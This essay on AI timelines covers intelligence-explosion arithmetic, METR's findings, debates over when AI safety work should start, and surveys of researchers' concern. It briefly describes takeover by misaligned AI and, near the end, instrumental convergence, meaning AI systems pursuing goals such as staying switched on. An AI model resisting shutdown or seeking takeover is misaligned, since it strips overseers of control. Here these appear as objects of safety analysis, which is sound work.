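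If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. If *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if *r* is above 1, each takes less time than the last. The table applies this arithmetic, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software efficiency by then |
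|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Never | |
| 1 | The same | Never | |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 33 months | 1,000,000 times higher |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 17 months | 1,000 times higher |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 13 months | About 130 times higher |

Estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. This is close to the middle case here.

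The last column shows that, at the low end of the estimates, software would have to become a million times as efficient before the pace of research rose tenfold, and it could reach a limit long before that. Even a thousandfold gain would be hard to achieve on the same computers. The value of *r* could also change, because returns may shrink as the best ideas run out. It is hard to estimate because companies have added researchers and computing power at the same time, so an estimate can credit the researchers with progress that came from having more computers for experiments.

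Even with *r* below 1, there could be a burst of progress. Forethought argues that soon after full automation, a company could run many times more AI systems as researchers than there are leading human researchers, which would immediately make research much faster. The value of *r* determines whether research then speeds up further or slows down.

### Computing power and training runs

The arithmetic above treats research as labour, but sceptics reply that research is limited by the capacity to test ideas. A company gains little from ten times as many ideas if it can test only twice as many. Cotra's calculation already includes a mild form of this limit, which is why a tenfold gain in labour yields only a doubling of progress. In a stricter form, each idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, so once the computers are always busy, extra researchers can help only by choosing better experiments.

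A reply from the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on the *AI 2027* page of the wiki about the blog, attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms, which get more out of the same computers. By that estimate, if algorithms improved ten times as fast and the stock of computers stopped growing, overall progress would still be five times as fast as before, so AI progress could accelerate without a growing stock of computers. This assumes that algorithms could improve ten times as fast without more computers for experiments, which is the point in dispute.

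In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the same limit to question METR's finding. He had largely confirmed the finding in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with that position. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for *training*, but he thinks growth in the computing used for *experiments* is a likely driver of the acceleration. If he is right, AI's share is smaller than 80 per cent. With a share of 40 per cent, for example, AI alone would make progress only 1.36 times as fast. That result would be much less unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model, and filtering by it would presumably give a later date.

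Commercial pressure is another possible cause of the speed-up. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to AI 2027, argues that competition between companies and countries probably drove progress in 2025 more than anything else. If so, some of the speed-up comes from people trying harder.

Training runs set another limit. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Suppose a company takes six months to produce a new model, and two of them go to a training run it cannot shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, new models would appear only three times as fast. But more efficient methods can get the same result from a shorter run, and a company can improve a model after its main training without starting again. Long runs would slow an intelligence explosion, especially at the start, but would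 not necessarily stop it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence available, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed computing power against other bottlenecks.

### Work whose results are hard to check

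Both the speed-up and most of the extrapolations concern tasks with clear answers. Companies train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks each attempt and rewards success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds none on a fourth, which has not been a focus of recent training, though there is too little data to be sure. Choosing a research direction differs from these tasks because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

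METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined public models on abilities that matter for AI research. In METR's earlier tests, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long they take a human, had doubled about every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

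Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

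The result for evaluation design fits poorly with the filtered model. In the model's median history, AI already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. A researcher of that standard would probably design a useful evaluation now and then. But evaluation design is only one kind of task, and METR tested public models, while Anthropic's staff work with stronger ones. It would also help to know how often METR's staff find an ordinary researcher's proposal useful.

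The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real research work. For September 2026, an extrapolation from the capabilities index implies that the best models can complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares figures for the same models, the extrapolation is still 33 times OpenAI's estimate and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

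Naam attributes the gap to the way people build benchmarks, which need tasks that a computer can mark and so leave out the unclear instructions and missing information of ordinary work. In an addendum, he answers several objections, including that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible at any length, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach an 80 per cent success rate, and may manage that only on very short ones. The measured task length would then reflect how people assign work more than what the model can do.

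Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published anything as detailed, which he calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. His comparison is therefore strong evidence against treating benchmark results as a measure of ordinary research ability, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, which concerns a different company and measures how fast its models improve rather than how long a task they can complete.

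Tadepalli's other argument concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings both SAR and TED-AI closer. People who forecast later dates often think the step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that question, so it should not change the mind of anyone who holds that view. The report is still relevant to when a seed AI will arrive, because a seed AI needs to be good only at AI research.

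### Why these dates come decades before the survey medians

The age of the surveys probably does not explain the gap. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) predates all of this evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gave a date around the middle of the century in the spring of 2026.

The gap exists partly because SAR covers one occupation that takes place almost entirely on computers, while HLMI also includes every physical task. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the same survey put the automation of AI researchers even later than HLMI.

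The measured speed-up alone does not justify a forecast of 2027. Someone who thinks that twenty years of work remained at the old pace, and that the pace has permanently doubled, should expect to finish in about 2037. To expect 2027, she would also have to believe either that much less work remains or that the pace will soon rise many times over. The AI Futures Project believes that much less work remains, since its straight-line extrapolation of research taste reaches SAR in 2027 without further acceleration. Its forecast for the period after SAR also relies on the pace rising many times over.

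Most survey respondents seem to hold neither belief, and nearly half of those asked in 2023 doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion. They also gave an overall impression, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolates from a particular measurement in explicit steps, which are easier to criticise and correct but not necessarily more accurate. Moravec also extrapolated from a measured trend, but he wrongly assumed that fast enough computers would be intelligent. The corresponding assumption in the 2027 forecasts is that progress on tasks a computer can score will carry over to the judgement that research requires.

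## Does a distant date justify leaving safety for later?

Someone who trusts the surveys more than the 2027 forecasts may conclude that safety work can wait. On this view, a seed AI is decades away, and research done now will probably be out of date by then or address the wrong design. Other problems already need the same people and money, so those should come first.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument in an early 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In a later written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people had not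 even landed on Mars. He told a conference in 2016 that he didn't object to committees studying the question but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

Ng's comparison depends less on the date than on his claim that nobody can yet do anything useful. Robin Hanson develops that claim in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post reviews a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wants AI researchers to start on safety now. Hanson compares this to warning people in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. He thinks people in such cases usually do best to collect general resources and wait until they know more. He would rather wait for concrete designs, since advanced AI might turn out to be many small services, none of which acts on the world as a whole.

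Russell wants the field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and to build machines that infer what people want. Hanson also thinks such an expensive change needs a much better case than Russell has made.

### Russell's asteroid

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell argues that if people detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, they would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take. When to start depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the problem arrives. Russell's book makes a similar point with a story, retold in Time, in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

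Russell also considers the Mars comparison false. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

The asteroid analogy is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the distant date. It is a weaker answer to Hanson, because people facing an asteroid would know what they had to deflect. He replies that an asteroid warning is specific, whereas the warning about AI is that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with people at some future time.

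Russell thinks the danger is distant. His own timeline is about eighty years, longer than a typical AI researcher's. The blogger Scott Alexander's case for starting now, quoted in *SSC Discussion*, does not depend on a near date either. It starts from the premises that people will "eventually" build human-level AI, that AI will eventually go far beyond that level, and that human survival will eventually depend on the AI's goals.

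### Etzioni's poll of AI researchers

In 2016, a dispute in *MIT Technology Review* was over whether experts who give a distant date must also think there is no threat. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to challenge the surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used in his book *Superintelligence*. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have a long record of significant contributions to the field.

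According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a mind much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows answered, 41 per cent of those asked.

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
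| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. By that standard, 74 of the 80 experts did not see AI as a threat.

Russell wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that the poll did not ask about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates, so Etzioni's inference would count two of the best-known people warning about AI among those who saw no danger. They add that by the same logic people should ignore climate change, and that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

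In Bostrom's survey, more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The 15 per cent includes moderate harm as well as catastrophe. Slate Star Codex gives the same group's average estimates as 13 per cent for "on balance bad" and 8 per cent for an existential catastrophe.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and maintained that his own article offered unique data. He did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years".

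Dafoe and Russell are right about that step, and the poll's answer options weaken it further. A fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", because that was more likely. The poll shows that few fellows expected superintelligence before March 2041, but not how many thought it could come by then.

### What a ten-year delay costs

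The case for starting early is strongest if safety research takes a long time. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of such research write that they expect HLMI later than AI scientists tend to. They want to start anyway because they think a good outcome will probably take several decades of research and coordination.

Suppose making a seed AI safe takes 20 years of research, and hiring more people doesn't shorten it because each stage builds on the last. Suppose also that the quartiles for the seed AI's arrival are 2039, 2050 and 2065, the dates the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave for AGI, and that the chance it has arrived rises evenly between them.

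If safety research takes 20 years and starts in 2026, it finishes in 2046, which is 7 years into the 11-year gap between the first quartile (2039) and the median (2050). The chance that AI arrives first is then 25 + 25 × 7/11, or about 41 per cent. If the research starts in 2036, it finishes in 2056, which is 6 years into the 15-year gap between the median and the third quartile (2065), and the chance is 50 + 25 × 6/15, or 60 per cent.

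| Research needed | AI arrives first if work starts in 2026 | AI arrives first if work starts in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 30% | 52% |
| 20 years | 41% | 60% |
| 25 years | 52% | 68% |

These chances assume that AI will arrive. The panel put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 per cent, which lowers the overall chances for 20 years of research to 33 and 48 per cent. The 20 years is also an assumption, since nobody knows how long the research will take. But waiting makes a similar difference in every row, between 17 and 22 percentage points, because the difference is the chance that AI arrives during the extra ten years.

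Waiting could still make sense if it made the research much quicker. If the work would take 20 years starting today, a team that starts in 2036 would have to finish it in less than ten years to be done first. Hanson's comparison with the year 1500 suggests he would expect at least that large a gain, since scholars then could have worked on nuclear safety for centuries without making progress. Russell's asteroid comparison suggests a much smaller gain. Their disagreement about waiting therefore depends partly on how much having a concrete AI design would speed up the work.

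Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much warning people will get. Hanson expects people to know a lot more a decade before the event, which would be enough time for a five-year programme but not for a 20-year one. Yudkowsky expects less warning. In remarks published by Econlib (2016), he describes how a technology can look fifty years away, still look fifty years away a decade later, and then look five years away after a sudden breakthrough. At that point, he says, it is really 2 to 20 years away. Dafoe and Russell cite the physicist Lord Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

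One such case does not show how often this happens, and people remember the surprises. But the forecast date for HLMI in the AI surveys has also moved quickly, coming forward by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A researcher waiting for a 25-year warning could have lost half of it in about a year.

A small group can do the first stages of a long sequence, so the example does not show that most AI researchers should change what they do. In his book, Russell quotes Alexander's remark that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminaries, without panicking or banning anything. Hanson complains that Russell then asks for much more than this.

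### Whether early research goes to waste

The philosopher Toby Ord wanted people to act early, but in *The timing of labour aimed at existential risk* (2014) he took seriously the risk that early work would be wasted. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this problem "nearsightedness", because the details of a threat are harder to see the further away it is. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

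Ord argued that some kinds of work should not wait, because they are worth more when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction prevents more wasted effort than a late one. A person who trains early has longer to use the skills. An hour spent on recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work by other people, who can deal with whatever problem turns out to matter. Since experts at the time expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, he recommended putting more effort into this preparatory work over the next decade and more into specific research after that.

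He was least sure about research that has to be done in sequence. He saw a reason to start some of it before the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years before, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. If safety research is like those examples, the 20 years assumed in the calculation above is far too long.

Yudkowsky and colleagues had given similar advice in 2010. They expected that learning how to reduce the risks would get easier as advanced AI came closer, so they favoured work whose benefits would compound. Of the research they proposed, the work that depended on a particular design has held up worst, which fits Ord's warning. Some of it concerned theoretical machines that make provably optimal improvements to themselves, and some concerned computer emulations of human brains, but today's leading systems are neither. They also proposed better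 forecasting and research on how to avoid an arms race in which the winner is whoever gives up most safety for speed, and both are still useful.

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, Shane Legg expressed doubt about working on friendliness without a concrete design. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness problems are AGI problems with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. He said he had worked out a handful of basic problems, and that people building AGI wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

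Legg answered that this did not change his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, and so unlikely to affect the future of humanity, because it was one small team among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in reaching AGI sooner unless you know the result will be good. A later commenter suggested that if Yudkowsky finished the theory while somebody else finished the AGI, people might be able to combine the two.

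The argument for waiting depends largely on whether people can add friendliness to a finished system. If friendliness is a property of the whole design, they can't, and the research has to start before the building does. If they can add it later, they lose less by waiting until there is a system to work on. Developers now mostly build a language model first and shape its behaviour afterwards. That is closer to Legg's order than to Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because nobody has yet seen whether the added behaviour survives repeated rounds of self-improvement.

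Legg's objection is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2008, because researchers now have capable systems to study, but how much weaker depends on when a seed AI arrives. Research on today's systems will probably apply to a seed AI built in 2027, which is likely to resemble them, but may not apply to one built in 2050. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years earlier, and that another nine years could bring equally large changes in the core technology. A distant date therefore makes today's technical research more likely to be wasted, even though it leaves more time for such research.

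### Problems that are already here

Ng and Etzioni thought talk of dangerous superintelligence drew attention away from jobs. In 2017, Ng said people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious problem of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). According to GeekWire, Etzioni called the Go-playing program AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and named jobs as a real concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who say such talk also distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI researchers have often given the problem low priority too. In the 2016 survey, 70 per cent agreed that the problem Russell describes is real and at least moderately important, but 63 per cent rated work on it at that time as less valuable than work on other problems in the field.

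This objection is about how to divide people and money. It can justify giving most of them to present harms, but it justifies giving none to seed AI only if even the first safety researcher would do more good elsewhere. The first few people to work on a problem usually each achieve more than the thousandth, so someone can think job losses matter more and still support a small early field of safety research. The objection also depends little on the date, because someone who lost her job to AI in 2027 would need help whether seed AI was one year away or fifty.

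### Extra weight for an early arrival

Even people who expect self-improving AI to arrive late usually allow some chance that it will arrive early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that the early case deserves more work than its probability alone would justify. If AI arrives early, only people already working on safety can help, so each of them makes a larger difference than if it arrives late, after many others have had time to contribute.

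Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one more researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios, which he asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate.

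| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "soon" to probability of "later" | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, compared with later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on safety by the deadline if AI comes later, compared with soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. So extra work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at a late one, even though a late arrival was four to five times as likely.

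This leaves out Ord's point that work done now can attract more people later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on each case grows exponentially from what people have already done. Adding 1 per cent to the total today then adds 1 per cent at the deadline, whenever it comes. The soon case's only advantage is that it had received about a third as much work, so the same effort is a larger share of the total. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on a late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on an early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models.

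The inputs were guesses by five to eight people, and the extremes of the first model are about 0.1 and 150, so the models are too uncertain to determine precisely how to divide effort. They show that neither case is obviously negligible, and that a low probability is not enough reason to dismiss an early arrival.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. The expert panel's quartiles imply a 41 per cent chance of arrival within 20 years and a 59 per cent chance of later arrival, a ratio of about 0.7. If the other medians stayed the same, extra work on an early arrival would be about ten times as valuable in the first model and twice as valuable in the second. Those medians have probably changed too, but even someone who accepts the panel's fairly late dates now has a stronger reason to prepare for an early arrival than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had.

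He also saw why people might avoid such work. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 per cent chance of seeming to have wasted them. A movement that sounds too sure of an early date could also lose its audience when the date passes.

### If the date is near

A near date can discourage safety work too, because people may think it is too late to help. Yudkowsky said in 2016 that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, partly because he thought he could do very little in less than 8. People whose work is slow have the same reason to concentrate on later dates, even if the early ones are quite likely.

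If a seed AI arrives in 2027, a 20-year research programme will not finish in time, whether it starts in 2026 or 2036. Even one that began in 2014 would have run for only 13 years. It is then more useful to ask which work can finish in time, or whether governments and companies can delay the AI. A one-year delay would double the time available for a one-year project starting in 2026, though it would hardly help a 20-year programme. Safety work is futile only if no useful project can finish before the AI arrives.

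Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much difference people can make if AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Full automation is roughly when a seed AI would exist. For 2027, the paper favours detailed plans that use existing techniques. For later dates, it places more value on outreach to students, or support for junior politicians who may reach higher office.

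If self-improving AI arrives early, there is more risk to reduce and fewer people are working on it, but a later arrival would give people time to build up resources. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. There would also be more ways to spend them, perhaps including AI systems that do safety research under human control.

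Forethought also estimates that, if people prevented AI from taking over, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent better with AI arriving in 2035 than in 2027. If it were 50 per cent better, someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good there. If she also thought 2035 twice as likely, she would have to cut it by more than 3 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet the 1.5-point threshold, but thinks that funders probably have more influence if AI arrives in the 2030s.

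These estimates are rough and depend on contested political judgements. The 2045 case scores worst largely because Forethought expects authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. The 2027 case loses value mainly because a few people might gain extreme power. Someone who weighed those dangers differently could rank the cases in the opposite order.

Ord now recommends planning for a wide range of dates. He gives a median of 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date suits him to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear would not help, because it will probably last until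 the events have begun.

Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that people who already work on AI safety may do too little work that takes more than five years to produce results. He had long assumed he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He wrote this in March 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. If someone now puts that chance at 60 per cent, the book keeps 40 per cent of its value. She should then write it only if, given time to take effect, it would do at least two and a half times as much good as the best project she could finish quickly.

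## What surveys and interviews show about timelines and interest in safety

People who expect advanced AI soon tend to be somewhat more concerned about its risks, but the link is weaker than one would expect from the arguments about waiting. AI researchers' support for safety work rose most in years when their timelines hardly changed. Researchers who care about safety also differ from their colleagues in what they have read and where they work, so it is hard to tell how much of their interest comes from their timelines.

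### Support for safety research since 2016

In three of its surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it had at the time. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, not at making them more capable. Their examples included making systems easier to interpret and studying long-term risks to human existence.

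| Survey | Number who answered | Wanted more priority for safety | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 2047 |

Active opposition was already rare in 2016. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that only 11 per cent of that year's respondents thought safety research had too much priority.

Support rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved by one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the date came forward by thirteen years, but support rose by only 2 points. Given the sample sizes, the true change in support could be anything from a rise of 10 points to a rise of 28 in the earlier period, and from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8 in the later one. Chance therefore cannot explain the earlier rise, and something other than the expected date must have changed researchers'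 minds before 2022.

The small rise in 2023 may understate how much opinion changed, because respondents were rating how much safety work they wanted relative to what society was already doing. Between the two surveys, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. A respondent who wanted twice as much safety work in 2022, and thought she had got it by 2023, should have switched to "about the same". Since the share who wanted more did not fall, researchers probably wanted more safety work in total than they had in 2022.

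Estimates of harm avoid this problem, and they moved the other way. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how likely it is to be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, such as by causing human extinction. The mean answer fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median was 5 per cent in all three surveys. Researchers therefore came to expect HLMI much sooner but did not become more pessimistic about it.

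One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He told Scientific American that the extinction scenarios left it unclear what the AI could do or when it would arrive. In 2023, AI Impacts limited its extinction question to the next 100 years for some respondents. Of these, 41 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent of those given no time limit. Most researchers who see a substantial risk evidently expect it within a century.

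People can support safety research without wanting AI to arrive later. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current pace and 39 per cent a faster one.

### Dates and concern in the same person

Averages for a whole field can hide a link between individuals' forecast dates and their concern about safety, so researchers have to compare both answers from the same respondent to find one. Grace and colleagues did not publish that comparison, but they released the anonymised data. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 800 people in the 2023 survey answered both the HLMI question and the safety research question, enough to detect even a fairly weak link.

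Published comparisons between groups give mixed evidence on whether expecting HLMI sooner raises concern. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, who gave earlier dates for HLMI, gave a median extinction risk of 10 per cent, twice that of respondents educated in Europe or North America. But when asked about the overall effects of HLMI, the Asian-educated group gave extremely bad outcomes the same 5 per cent probability as everyone else, and gave extremely good outcomes a higher probability than the North American group did.

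In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, who were already worried about AI, estimated when AGI would arrive and how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median date was 2033 and their median risk was 25 per cent. Those who gave earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates (0.25²). Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation was wide, from about −0.48 to just above zero.

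These people's timelines were more clearly related to what they wanted to fund. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

How people come to join such a group could hide part of the link. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety unless she is unusually worried for some other reason. The group would contain few people who expect AGI late and are relaxed about it, so the correlation would be weaker than among AI researchers in general.

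In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel wrote to AI researchers to ask when they expected AI to match humans and whether people were sufficiently aware of the risks. His interviews show which timelines and views of the risk individual researchers held together, but not how common each combination was, because he chose whom to approach and the number who replied was small.

Vael Gates asked a larger group about similar topics, interviewing 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading conferences. At some point in their interviews, 73 of the 97 (75 per cent) said that people would eventually build advanced AI, which Gates described as general systems that could perhaps replace all current human jobs. Of those 73, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years, 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years and 18 per cent later, while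 28 per cent gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer. Only about a quarter of all the interviewees therefore named a date within 50 years.

Gates then raised the alignment problem with the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. He asked the interviewees to judge the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Many of these researchers were apparently forming an opinion as they spoke. Common objections were that developers would solve the problem in their normal work, that they would test systems before releasing them, and that people are not perfectly aligned with one another either.

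Most people who accepted the argument expected advanced AI, but a smaller share of those who expected advanced AI accepted the argument. This difference arises because more people expected advanced AI (73) than accepted the argument (55), so it is not evidence that concern leads to belief in AI more than the reverse. If 46 people held both views, for example, they would make up 84 per cent of those who accepted the argument but only 63 per cent of those who expected advanced AI. Any other overlap would give the same ratio between the two percentages.

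Of the 55 researchers who told Gates whether they would work on the problem themselves, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or better incentives. The others mostly said that it was not their problem, that they had different skills and interests, or that they wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. The belief that advanced AI was far off was not among the main reasons, though Gates seldom put the question to people who thought it would never come. Many more researchers seem to support safety research than want to do it. In the AI Impacts survey that summer, 68 per cent wanted society to give it more priority.

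### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field used 42 of Gates's interviews to find the most common objections to AI safety, and based a survey on them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the answers of 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to a seed AI.

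In this group, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 against 2.40 for academics. However, the percentages Field gives for each type of job fit a total of 86 people, only eight of whom worked on safety.

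The statement about worrying also mixes a date with a judgement. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 might disagree with it, but so would someone who expects AGI in 2100 and thinks people should prepare for it now. A person's answer therefore doesn't show when they expect AGI. The "timelines" elsewhere in Field's results don't show this either, because they are preferences about how soon people *should* build AGI.

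Some people who expected a distant date still took catastrophes seriously. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least 19 per cent agreed with both (42 + 77 − 100). Some of them may have been thinking of other dangers, such as the misuse of AI by governments or criminals.

Field's main finding is that the least concerned people knew the least about safety research. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among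 people familiar with that term, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others.

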